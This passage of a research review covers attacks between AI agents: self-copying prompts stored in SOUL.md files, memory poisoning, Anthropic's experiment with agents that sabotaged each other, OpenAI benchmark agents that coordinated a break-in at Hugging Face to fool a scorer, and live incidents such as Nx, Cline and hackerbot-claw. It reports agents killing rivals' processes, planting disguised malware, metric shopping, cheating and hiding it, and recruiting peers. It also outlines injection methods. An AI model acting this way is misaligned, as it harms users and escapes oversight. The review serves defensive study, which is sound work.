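0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 ≈ 0.50

If each infected agent meets three clean agents before somebody resets it, the reproduction number is 3 × 0.50 = 1.5, and ten infected agents lead to about 580 new cases in the tenth generation. If the harness makes SOUL.md read-only, and every infection then spreads like those in other files, the reproduction number falls to 3 × 0.17 = 0.51, and the outbreak ends after about 20 infections, including the first ten. Each infected agent would have to meet six clean agents for the outbreak to keep growing.

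I think the second figure is a rough guide. The agents chose where to save the message, and it may have had less influence on those that kept it out of SOUL.md. The search also gave more points for infecting SOUL.md than other files, so it favoured texts that depend on that file. A search run with SOUL.md set to read-only might find texts that spread better through other files.

### Paraphrase, copying and selection

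Ideologies changed as agents retold them in their own words. One text about the rights of AI systems lost any mention of rights and became a custom of treating the next agent as real. Another, which claimed that agents owe their existence to American technology, ended up being about the Linux operating system. In some chains, the infection rate did not fall as the ideology faded, because agents kept passing on whatever was left.

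Agents that paraphrase a message may leave out its request to be passed on. A text that tells agents to copy it word for word avoids this. If each paraphrase had a one in five chance of losing the request, only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the chains would still contain it after ten hops, while exact copies would all contain it. The search keeps whatever is still spreading, so it ends up with texts that include instructions to copy them exactly, though nobody asked for that feature.

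Exact copying still allows occasional changes. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran the four task texts for 20 hops, with SOUL.md as the only file kept between meetings. The texts about marking and deleting files stayed mostly identical to the originals. The advertising and installation texts changed, and some new versions infected more agents than the originals. Some changes added the names of agents that had supposedly passed the text on before, and others softened an order into a suggestion.

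This shows that selection can work on such messages without an attacker, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the researchers tested each version in only 50 meetings. If the true infection rate is 55%, chance alone will often move the measured rate up or down by seven percentage points, and the best of several versions will tend to look better than it is.

Many of the evolved texts also share a strange style, with talk of consciousness, survival after a context wipe, resonance and networks of nodes. Kimi wrote about consciousness or persistence in 96% of texts that had gone through no selection, compared with 99% of the evolved ones, so the style comes largely from Kimi rather than from selection. It may help a message spread a little, since removing it usually weakened the harmful ideologies. The tasks mostly spread about as well without it, so a filter that looks for mystical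 language would miss tasks written in a plain style.

### One paragraph of warning

The most effective defence in these experiments was a paragraph at the end of SOUL.md. It warns the agent about messages that spread themselves and tells it not to comply with a request to do something and pass it on. The researchers wrote it in one attempt. With this paragraph in place, the four task texts completely stopped spreading. Some warned agents persuaded the infected agent to clean its own SOUL.md.

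The texts had evolved against agents without the warning, so the researchers repeated the search with the warning in place, using Haiku 4.5. Kimi could see the agents' refusals and what it had to get past. After 15 generations and more than 150 texts, none spread beyond one hop. The best one, which hinted at passing the message on instead of ordering it, infected the next agent about 5% of the time.

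The warning probably works because it targets the open request for copies, which these texts need in order to spread. Agents recognise a text that makes this request and soon stop passing on one that doesn't. This argument covers only the kind of text that the search can produce. A jailbreak that makes the model ignore its system prompt might defeat the warning, and the researchers tested the warning against evolved texts on only one model.

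It also wouldn't help against a message that contains no request, because the agent would have nothing to refuse. Papadopoulos and colleagues mention a study of subliminal transmission by Weckbecker and colleagues, in which specially selected tokens in harmless-looking discussions shifted other agents' preferences for certain animals. However, shifting an agent's preference for an animal is very different from making it delete files.

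The warning may interfere with ordinary work, because agents in a team often have to do something and pass it on, and a cautious agent might refuse a legitimate handover. Peigné and colleagues found this kind of trade-off in their simulated laboratory. The experiments with the warning measured spread but not how often agents refused legitimate requests.

Having a task also reduced infection, mainly by distracting the agent. An infected agent would start up, return to its unfinished project and fail to pass the message on. The message could stay in its SOUL.md, though, so it might still spread when the agent had less to do. Agents with no task and an empty SOUL.md were the easiest to infect. A colourful personality did not protect agents from the task texts. For example, one agent that spoke like a pirate installed the program and saved the text while staying in character.

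### Failure on a simulated social network

Agents were more suspicious when the researchers described the contact as a social network. To test this further, they built a copy of Moltbook and let six agents fill it with posts. A clean agent then visited the site with an evolved text as the newest post. If the agent saved the text, the harness wiped the agent's context, moved the site forward two hours and let the agent post. That post became the attack on the next agent.

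The search found posts that infected a first agent, but none that spread to a second. The first agent reworded the message in the philosophical style of the posts around it, and the new version no longer persuaded other agents. This happened even when the task was harmless, and even when the agents had an empty SOUL.md.

The researchers had some success only when ordinary software did the copying instead of the agent. They changed the program in the installation text so that it overwrote the victim's SOUL.md. The resulting posts infected the next agent about 60% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and 5% on GPT-5.4, but did not work on Haiku 4.5.

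A 5% success rate may be enough for spread on a social network, because a post can have many readers. If 30 clean agents read each infected post, the reproduction number is 30 × 0.05 = 1.5. The failures don't rule out spread either. The researchers tested one reader at a time and could easily have missed a success rate of 1%, which would be enough for growth if each post had more than 100 readers. On the real Moltbook, however, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts and probably no successful spread.

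### Writing to memory, and exploiting what is already there

A mind virus must get a victim to save it, and studies of memory poisoning disagree about how hard that is. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, tried to make Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex overwrite their own instruction files with text from outside. They report that this was difficult, but give no numbers for these early attempts. They then planted hostile instructions in the files themselves and gave the agents ordinary tasks, with ten trials for each combination:

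| Model | Add code that reveals a private key | Install an outdated, insecure package | Recommend a certain credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The stronger models never revealed the key, but they often followed an instruction that looked like a normal preference. GPT-5.2's zero is misleading because the model accepted the instruction to install the package but told the user to install it, and in one case it copied the instruction into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace.

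Refusing an instruction doesn't remove it. In a longer test, Opus 4.7 refused to reveal the key but left the instruction in the file every time. If the user later switches to a cheaper model, that model will read it too. Haiku 4.5 followed the same instruction in 60% of first sessions and 100% of later ones, apparently because code from the first session made the request look normal.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, found that it can be easy to plant false memories in an AI assistant. Their attacker hides text in a document that the user gives to the assistant, and the text makes the assistant save a false memory about the user. With false preferences and beliefs, this worked 99.8% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 64.2% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With memories meant to influence later actions, such as where to send files, it worked 91.5% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 6.5%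 on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Pulipaka and colleagues also used a search to improve their text, and a simpler text from earlier work succeeded only 4.2% of the time on GPT-5.5. The assistants they tested had a tool for saving facts about the user, while Gadgil and colleagues attacked files that tell a coding agent how to behave. GPT-5.5 did better with memory set-ups modelled on Claude's or Gemini's. So I think the claim that writing is hard applies to instruction files and fairly simple attacks.

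Attackers can also reach OpenClaw's files. In an example from *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.4 read an attacker's email disguised as a note the user had sent themselves. The agent wrote the memory the attacker had supplied into the user's profile and left the email out of its summary, so the user saw nothing unusual.

A saved memory has an effect only if the assistant retrieves it and acts on it. In one set-up, where a separate program decides what to save and retrieve, Sonnet 4.6 went through these steps on related requests:

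5.5% saved × 94% retrieved × 60% acted on ≈ 3%

For other models, the corresponding figure reached 66%. Unrelated requests rarely brought up the false memory.

*MemoryDojo* (2026) describes why one hostile text can matter for so long. It writes the memory after session t as

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

where U is the process that updates the memory and τₜ is the record of what the agent read and did in that session. Each memory builds on the last, so a false entry can influence what the agent does and saves later, even if the attacker changed only one tool result.

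Warnings were less reliable here than against mind viruses. Telling GPT-5.5 not to save memories based on instructions in an outside document lowered the attack's success rate only from 99.8% to 94.6%. A longer warning, which the researchers improved with a search, lowered it to 1.2%, but an attack adapted to that warning succeeded 15.2% of the time. On Kimi K2.6, the adapted attack succeeded 64.6% of the time. The warning about mind viruses describes text that contains instructions to copy it, which a false memory about the user doesn't need.

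*MemPoison* (2026) similarly reports that defences that check memories as the agent writes them work much less well when the attack goes beyond a plainly false entry, for instance when a memory stays dormant until a certain situation arises. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) also finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

Gadgil and colleagues planted instructions directly. Attackers may be able to do the same, because people copy instruction files from public repositories, and anyone who can get a pull request accepted can change a project's file. These routes weaken the objection that direct planting gives the attacker too much access. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) makes that criticism of earlier studies that assume access to the memory or the agent.

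Santos de Moura and Güler (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, tested that route on newer models. They gave agents hostile instruction files containing either arguments for removing security checks or demands to remove them. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, ran on Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and mentioned the file almost only in its reasoning, which the developer may never read. Agents sometimes wrote vulnerable code even after flagging the file as an attack.

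### A real but limited risk

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk. One of their reasons is that searching for a text that works takes effort and may fail. I find this the weakest part of their case. Microsoft's relay game spread through all six test agents, and Microsoft mentions no such search in its report. An attacker also has to find a working text only once, and others can then reuse it.

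They also argue that attackers seldom need a mind virus. Compromising one agent on a shared computer exposes all the others, and on Moltbook it's easier to flood the site with posts. Mind viruses may become more useful inside companies, where attackers might be able to reach an agent with valuable permissions only through other agents. The coding team with a single go-between resembled that situation, and the ideas mostly failed at the second hop. That result supports the researchers' view for now, although they had evolved the ideas for a fully connected team.

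Another reason is that training against jailbreaks also protects against harmful mind viruses, though it protects less against messages that seem harmless. GPT-5.4 rejected the AI supremacy text but spread the task texts, one of which only advertised a cryptocurrency.

The warning is the best argument for the verdict, and not every agent would need it. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and warned agents never catch or spread the message, warning a random third of agents brings the number down to 1. If the number is 5, four fifths would need the warning. The developers of a popular harness could reach many agents at once by adding the warning to the default SOUL.md, though agents whose owners have already replaced that file might miss it.

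The verdict also rests on older models. The latest Claude and OpenAI models with reported infection rates are Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so there are no such results for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 or Opus 5.5. Sonnet 4.6's immunity gives some reason to expect its successors to resist, but no one has searched for instructions that spread specifically in Sonnet 5.5. I am more cautious about GPT-5.5, which follows a susceptible model and saved nearly every false preference that Pulipaka and colleagues tried to plant.

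## Summer 2026: Agents that attack or recruit each other without an outside attacker

Agents can attack each other, or recruit each other into an attack, even when nobody has designed a hostile text to make them do so. In August 2026, Anthropic described copies of one model that sabotaged each other because they had conflicting instructions. Two weeks later, investigators reported that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

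### Three agents and one backend

The conflict experiment comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). The company's Frontier Red Team ran three copies of the same model in Claude Code, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine held a Python backend, the server side of an application. The researchers told one agent to migrate the backend to Rust, one to Go and one to TypeScript. Each run lasted four hours. The agents did not know about each other at first.

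None of the agents was instructed to attack the others, but each could finish its job only by replacing what the others had built. Suppose the Go agent starts its new server and a few minutes later finds a Rust program running in its place. It hasn't been told of any other agent with a competing task, so it suspects an intruder. It stops the Rust program, restarts its own server and adds a watchdog, a script that repeats both steps whenever the Rust program comes back. The Rust agent now finds a script that keeps killing its server, which looks like malware, so it writes its own watchdog. The two scripts then keep stopping each other's servers without any further decision by either model.

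All the models Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. This was false at first but became true once the first agent retaliated, and each countermeasure then gave the other agents better evidence for it.

The agents disabled each other's user accounts, repeatedly found and killed rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust server identify itself as the TypeScript server so that the TypeScript agent's watchdog would leave it alone. Opus 4.8 disguised its kill script as a system health monitor. Mythos Preview, from Anthropic's more powerful Mythos line, considered revoking the others' administrator rights. It noted that this might harm real colleagues, but that an endless fight might make the backend unusable.

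Anthropic calls some of these programs self-replicating malware. Unlike an agent worm, they don't need a model to pass them on. Trust labels would not have stopped them, because each agent was following an order from its own legitimate user. Tighter permissions, such as those in the capability registry that Cai and colleagues proposed, would have helped more.

Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real deployments inspired the test, but gives no details of those cases. It also reports no runs in which the agents knew about each other from the start, so it's unclear how much of the conflict came from not knowing about each other and how much from their incompatible orders.

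### How the conflicts ended

Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and sorted them by outcome. A conflict ended by force if one agent locked the others out, in passivity if all but one agent refused to continue, and in a truce if all the agents agreed to a resolution, such as standing down. The remaining conflicts never settled.

About 118 of 120 runs with Mythos 5 (98%) ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

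The 98% describes how the runs ended and is weak evidence of how peaceful they were. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. On a real server, the lockout could have interrupted the service or destroyed somebody's work before the agent reversed it.

Agents that made peace had usually recognised that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They apologised in text files or in the notes attached to their code changes, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity and that it had behaved badly.

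A truce can still go against what the users wanted. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a contest between the three versions of the application. In one run, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". The other two agents lost and gave up their tasks, though no user had approved the deal.

The agents in each run were also copies of one model, which may have made it easier for them to agree. The experiment provides no evidence about a truce between agents from different companies.

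### 70,000 messages between agents meant to work alone

For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a test program through a specified flaw. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, and many agents given impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but on 8 July one started a message board that others could read.

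By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent each other over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

Wijk and colleagues sorted the messages by their opening words. About 37,000 shared information or ideas, 19,000 asked for something, and fewer than 4,000 coordinated work, for instance by claiming a task or telling others to wait. The count for coordination is probably too low, because an assignment written as a reply counts as shared information.

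Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the agents' organisation as a sprawling hierarchy. One agent took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, and had the same task but a larger budget. It sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. But it was not a main coordinator of the Hugging Face attack, and the agents' rules for holds and vetoes worked only some of the time. In one case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, received no answer and went ahead.

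Agents began to sign messages on 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name. At least 19 of them published keys, and they signed 429 messages. One agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Recruiting agents with little to lose

In the clearest attempts at persuasion, agents tried to recruit others for experiments on the benchmark itself, separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Some of these experiments could ruin the run of the agent that carried them out, so recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets or had already seen a forbidden answer. The agents called the latter "poisoned" because they believed the scorer would disqualify them. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, so the recruiters were wrong to think that poisoned agents had nothing to lose.

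One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent replied that the first was poisoned anyway, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. In its reasoning, the first agent mentioned a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, then considered fairness, and finally decided to go ahead. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

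In another case, one agent urged a second to try something that might permanently crash the second agent. The second agent agreed, announced the test and never reported back. Other agents on the board then warned everyone not to repeat the test.

### Persuasion, imitation or the same reasoning

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it. They may have persuaded each other through arguments and assignments, or joined because others had. Or they may have reached the same conclusion separately, because nearly all of them were copies of one model with similar tasks.

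Wijk and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and label their reasons. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore an opportunity | 44 |
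| Assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Help peers | 21 |

These figures suggest that most agents joined for reasons related to their own tasks, and that assignments and appeals to solidarity mattered less. But the list has no category for joining because others had, so it can't measure imitation. One agent did reason this way: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

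The labels are uncertain because Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their analysis and had no time to check the labels in detail. Copies of Sol had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reading about. An agent's written reasoning may also omit what influenced the agent.

The timing is better evidence. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part before one of them confirmed a way to read files from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds more joined within hours. Most agents therefore did not come up with the attack independently. But the news may have given them only the opportunity, and nearly all of them may have taken it because they ran on the same model.

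Anthropic's other experiments show how similarly copies of a model can behave. When 30 agents started on a game at the same moment, 18 gave their code branch the same name. In a writing workshop, agents in several separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though they could not have copied the title from each other.

On OpenAI's board, the transcripts sometimes show whether an agent copied an idea. One agent made a folder where others could leave it messages. About five hours later, a second agent made one too and described this in its reasoning as a new convention. Wijk and colleagues believe the second agent came up with the idea independently. Later, a third agent looked at an existing folder, noted the convention and copied it by making its own.

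The same method would not settle why agents joined the attack. An agent that read a post and then joined may have responded to the facts in it, to the example of its peers or to a request. To separate these, researchers could save an agent's context from just before it found the board, then continue from that point many times with different versions of the board. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

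| What the agent sees | Share that attack |
|---|---|
| No board | 2% |
| A working method, with no mention of other agents | 80% |
| The method, and news that 300 agents are using it | 85% |
| The method, the news and a request to join | 90% |

In this example, the method accounts for most of the joining, and imitation and persuasion each add five percentage points. If the second row were 10% and the third 80%, imitation would be the main cause. Running the same test on a different model would show how much of the joining depends on the agents being copies of each other.

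Wijk and colleagues could not test the main model this way, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. Their final set of transcripts came largely from a search for agents that had used the board, so they can't tell from it how often agents without the board attacked Hugging Face. Training may also have mattered. According to one researcher, OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could make a stranger's request look like part of the job.

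Copies of the model did not all behave the same way. One agent judged the uploads to Hugging Face to be malicious and did not take part. Another asked the board whether it should email a dataset's owner for access, and obeyed when a peer vetoed this as social engineering. The peer appears to be the agent that had found the way to read Hugging Face's files. Its veto is good evidence that a message could change what another agent did, in this case by making it more cautious.

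### Why only the first case is an attack on agents

In Anthropic's experiment, agents disabled other agents' accounts, killed their processes and undid their work. These actions count as an attack on agents, although no outsider started it and most of it bypassed the victims' models. Harm alone would not make them an attack, as another of Anthropic's tests shows. Agents sharing a job queue sent 2.4 million requests in one run, and the system accepted only 117 jobs. The agents blocked each other, but each was only trying to get its own jobs through.

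The agents on OpenAI's board attacked a company's servers and tried to fool a scorer, but mostly treated each other as allies. Most of those that joined were still pursuing their original goal, a passing score, so nobody needed to take control of them.

The pressure on reluctant recruits was the closest thing to an attack on agents, because it led some of them to risk their own tasks for the group. But the recruiters were open about what they wanted and what the recruits might lose, and nothing suggests they knew their argument about poisoning was false. An outsider with access to the board could have used the same argument dishonestly. Messages were unsigned for most of that week, so a recruit would have had little chance of telling an outsider's message from a real recruiter's.

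## Up to December 2026: Which attacks on deployed agents are confirmed

Outsiders have attacked agents that companies and developers were using for real work. The best-documented cases come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. In August 2025, malware instructed developers' coding agents to look for secrets on their owners' computers. In January 2026, somebody apparently hijacked an agent that sorted bug reports. In February 2026, an automated attacker tried to make a project's AI code reviewer act against the project, but the reviewer refused.

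### A scale of evidence

News reports use the word "attack" for everything from a hostile sentence on a web page to a theft. It helps to ask how far each case went:

- **Attempt:** somebody found a hostile instruction where a deployed agent could read it.
- **Obedience:** a deployed agent carried out the instruction.
- **Second infection:** that agent passed the instruction to another agent, which also obeyed.
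- **Several hops:** the instruction kept spreading from there.
- **Damage:** somebody lost data, money or control of a system.

Damage doesn't require any spread, because a single hijacked agent can leak a password. Whether the attacker was an AI is a separate question.

### Nx: malware that gave orders to coding agents

Nx is a tool that JavaScript developers use to build their software. It was downloaded 4.6 million times a week from npm, a public registry of code packages, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). An attacker stole the token (a kind of password) that the Nx team used to publish Nx, and on 26 August 2025 began publishing versions that contained malware. These versions stayed online for just over five hours according to *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025), or four according to a summary of Nx's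 own account, Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*.

The malware collected passwords and tokens from the developer's computer and published them on GitHub under the developer's account. It also looked for three coding agents (Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q), started them with their permission checks switched off, and told them to list files that might be worth stealing. The agents received this instruction as a request from their user, so a trust label would not have marked it as coming from outside.

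Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* measured how well this worked, using data from over a thousand victims. About half had at least one of the three agents installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini's default limits on which folders it can open blocked almost a quarter of its attempts. The attacker changed the prompt twice during the attack. One version told the agent it was doing an authorised security test, which made refusals more common.

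The agents helped to steal files in under a quarter of all cases. Only half of the victims had an agent, so the rate among those who did may have been close to half. But many of these agents searched only Nx's own folder and listed about 15 harmless files. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files stolen with the agents' help, compared with over 2,000 in the attack as a whole, so ordinary code did most of the damage. The attacker, or someone else with the leaked tokens, later made over 6,700 private code repositories public.

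The Nx attack is the best evidence that deployed agents have obeyed an attacker, because the malware published what the agents found. Nothing suggests that any agent passed the order on, or that an AI planned the attack. The security company Snyk reports an estimate that Claude Code wrote the code contribution that introduced the original flaw, which would mean that an AI helped create the flaw, but not that an AI exploited it.

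### Cline: an instruction in the title of a bug report

Cline is a coding agent. In December 2025, its developers added another agent, running on Claude, to sort the bug reports on Cline's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, the harness pasted the report's title into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) compares this to giving every GitHub user access to a command line.

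The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and tested it on a copy of the project. His title imitated an error message, much as Triedman and colleagues had done, and asked the agent to install a helper program. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instruction in every test. Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company, but he got no proper reply until he published *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) on 9 February.

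By then, somebody else had used his idea. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found that on 28 January an account with a name resembling one of GitHub's own had filed a report on the real project. Its title closely followed the text in Khan's test copy, which was public. Five minutes later, the account closed the report and changed the title to "user error". (Khan says he never tested on Cline's own repository, according to the AI Incident Database.)

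The sorting agent had no access to Cline's publishing tokens, but the nightly release job did, and the agent's job shared a store of temporary files with it. Code that ran in the agent's job could leave files there for the release job to load. Khan noticed suspicious failures in the release job between 31 January and 3 February.

Cline removed the agent within half an hour of Khan's publication and replaced its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token. On 17 February, somebody used the still-valid token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw. That version was available for about eight hours and was downloaded about 4,000 times, according to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Some of those downloads may have been automated, so the number of affected machines could be lower.

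The sorting agent very likely obeyed the title. Bargury is highly confident in this explanation. Khan calls it the most obvious path but says the attacker's way in is unclear. Rizwan explains how the flaw could be used but does not say who stole the token. The agent's log from 28 January would probably settle the question, but none of the three accounts includes it.

The package installed an ordinary copy of OpenClaw on developers' computers, with no hostile instructions, so this was not a second infection. Bargury thinks the attacker was a human bug hunter, partly because the install was harmless and partly because the same account had just tried a different attack on a test project that New Relic had set up for bug hunters. Rizwan rates the actual impact as low. Bargury objects that the breach was as serious as a breach can be, since the same token could have delivered real malware.

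### hackerbot-claw: an AI reviewer that refused

On 20 February 2026, someone created a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. According to the software company Datadog, it opened 16 pull requests and filed two bug reports across nine repositories between 27 February and 2 March (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, *When an AI agent came knocking*).

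Most of these attacks exploited automation that ran a stranger's code or text with the project's own permissions, and no AI was on the receiving side. Google's ADK had the same kind of weakness. In *hackerbot-claw*, Sharma (2026) says in different places that the account ran its code in at least four, five or six of seven projects. Four of these cases are well supported, including one at Datadog that Hamsen and colleagues confirm.

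In the project ambient-code, the account attacked an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the project's instructions file, CLAUDE.md, before reviewing pull requests. The attacker sent a pull request that replaced the file with instructions to alter the project's front page, save the change and post a false approval. Claude recognised the attack within 82 seconds, refused and posted a warning. Twelve minutes later, the attacker tried again with a version that resembled an ordinary consistency policy, and Claude refused that too.

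Other defences besides Claude's refusal held in part during the campaign, although Sharma calls it the only one that held. Limits on the reviewer's tools kept it from changing files, but it could still post comments, so a more gullible model could have posted the false approval. At Datadog, the attacker got code to run, but the company's rules kept it from changing the main version of the software.

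The account also filed two bug reports at Datadog with instructions for a Claude agent that sorted bug reports. In one, the attacker told the agent to label every open report, and in the other, to edit the file that lists who is responsible for the code. Claude refused both times. The attacker had evidently read the agent's defensive instructions, because the text included orders to ignore specific parts of them.

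Four refusals out of four are encouraging but weak evidence, because an attack that works one time in three would fail four times in a row about 20% of the time. Hamsen and colleagues cite tests in which an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of succeeding against Opus 4.6, and one with only ten attempts had a 58.4% chance against the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The campaign did its most serious damage to Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Eilon Cohen, 2026) describes how the attacker stole a powerful token, deleted 97 releases and published a tampered Trivy extension for a popular code editor. As in the Nx attack, the extension started coding agents with their permission checks off. It could start five agents, and it gave them a prompt of about 2,000 words that presented stealing passwords as a legal duty.

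A later version told the agents to put what they found in a GitHub repository with a particular name. Eilon Cohen found no public repository with that name. Perhaps nobody installed the extension, or the agents refused. The earlier version told them to use any available channel, such as email, so stolen data might also have left by a route nobody checked.

### Was hackerbot-claw an AI?

If the account's description of itself is accurate, one Claude model tried to hijack another. But anyone can write such a description, and a person might use it to conceal their own role. Sharma treats the attacker as an autonomous bot, but Eilon Cohen concludes that a person chose the targets and strategy and used a language model to carry out the attacks.

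The main evidence for automation is speed. The account once made its first change to a copied project 11 seconds after copying it. A person can't write an attack that fast, but an ordinary script can upload one prepared in advance, so speed doesn't show that a language model took part. The rewording at ambient-code is better evidence of that, although a person could easily have done it in twelve minutes.

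Some of the account's activity also suggests that a person was involved. Ten of its 69 automated profile updates were started manually, in four sessions at fairly regular hours. After the theft from Trivy, the account updated its public profile less often, which made it less conspicuous. An agent with suitable instructions could also have done these things.

Outsiders therefore have to infer the attack's author from behaviour that people, scripts and models can all produce. The company that ran the attacker's model could check its records if it could identify the customer. Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* also reports that attribution is getting harder because newer models reveal less of their reasoning.

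### A planted file, a wiki and two demonstrations

The company Forever Security found a hostile AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. The file looked like engineering notes but told coding agents to install malware and steal login tokens. The company says it stopped the attack before any serious damage, but TechRadar does not make clear how far the customer's agent had got. Forever Security doesn't know where the file came from but suspects a website placed it there through the browser. In the company's tests, the file worked on Codex and Claude Code.

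*互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 极客公园 (GeekPark), summarises a September 2026 Reuters report that agents had made over 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a small German wiki for programmers. The agents, which apparently belonged to OpenAI, used the wiki to tell each other how to cheat on tasks and hide it. When an administrator began to delete their pages in alphabetical order, one agent directed the others to a page whose name began with ZZZ. Like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, they influenced each other, but there is no sign that anyone hijacked them.

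Also in September, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its AI attacker, had found prompt injections that copy themselves. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents in simulations copied the text into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulated tools and plans to train future models to resist such text.

In October, the security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin demonstrated attacks in which one agent passes a hostile instruction to another as if it were a normal task. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026) reports that he used systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase and the US government, among others. In some cases, the method gives the attacker access to a company's internal servers. The flaw at Google had a severity score of 8 out of 10, and the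 one at the security company Rapid7 had a score of 2.7. Both companies have fixed their flaws. Mohiuddin calls the method "protocol pivoting", while another researcher, Markus Vervier, considers it a form of prompt injection.

### The cases on the scale

The table includes cases covered earlier in this report's history of these attacks. "Live" means an attack or other incident involved agents in real use, outside a researcher's test.

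| Case | Kind | Agent obeyed | Second agent infected | Several hops | Damage | AI attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx | Live | Yes | No sign | No sign | Yes, mostly through ordinary code | No sign |
| Cline | Live | Very likely | No sign | No sign | Unauthorised release | Probably a person |
| hackerbot-claw, reviewing and sorting agents | Live | No | No | No | None through these agents | Probably in part |
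| hackerbot-claw, Trivy extension | Live | Unknown | No sign | No sign | No theft found | Probably in part |
| File in Downloads folder | Live | Unclear | No sign | No sign | Nothing serious | Unknown |
| Hostile web pages | Live | Not confirmed | No sign | No sign | Not confirmed | Unknown |
| Hostile Moltbook posts | Live | Some did | Possibly | Probably not | Not confirmed | Unknown |
| OpenAI agents on DseWiki and at Hugging Face | Live, no known hijacking | – | – | – | Break-in at Hugging Face | Yes, but not against agents |
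| Google ADK | Flaw | No known attack | – | – | – | – |
| Zenity Labs' link on Moltbook | Demonstration | Yes | Unclear | No sign | None | No |
| Microsoft's relay message | Demonstration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Private test data leaked | No |
| ClawWorm | Demonstration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in the laboratory | No |
| GPT-Red's self-copying text | Demonstration | Yes | Yes, in simulation | Not reported | None | Yes |
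| Mohiuddin's attacks | Demonstration | Yes | Yes | Not reported | None reported | No |

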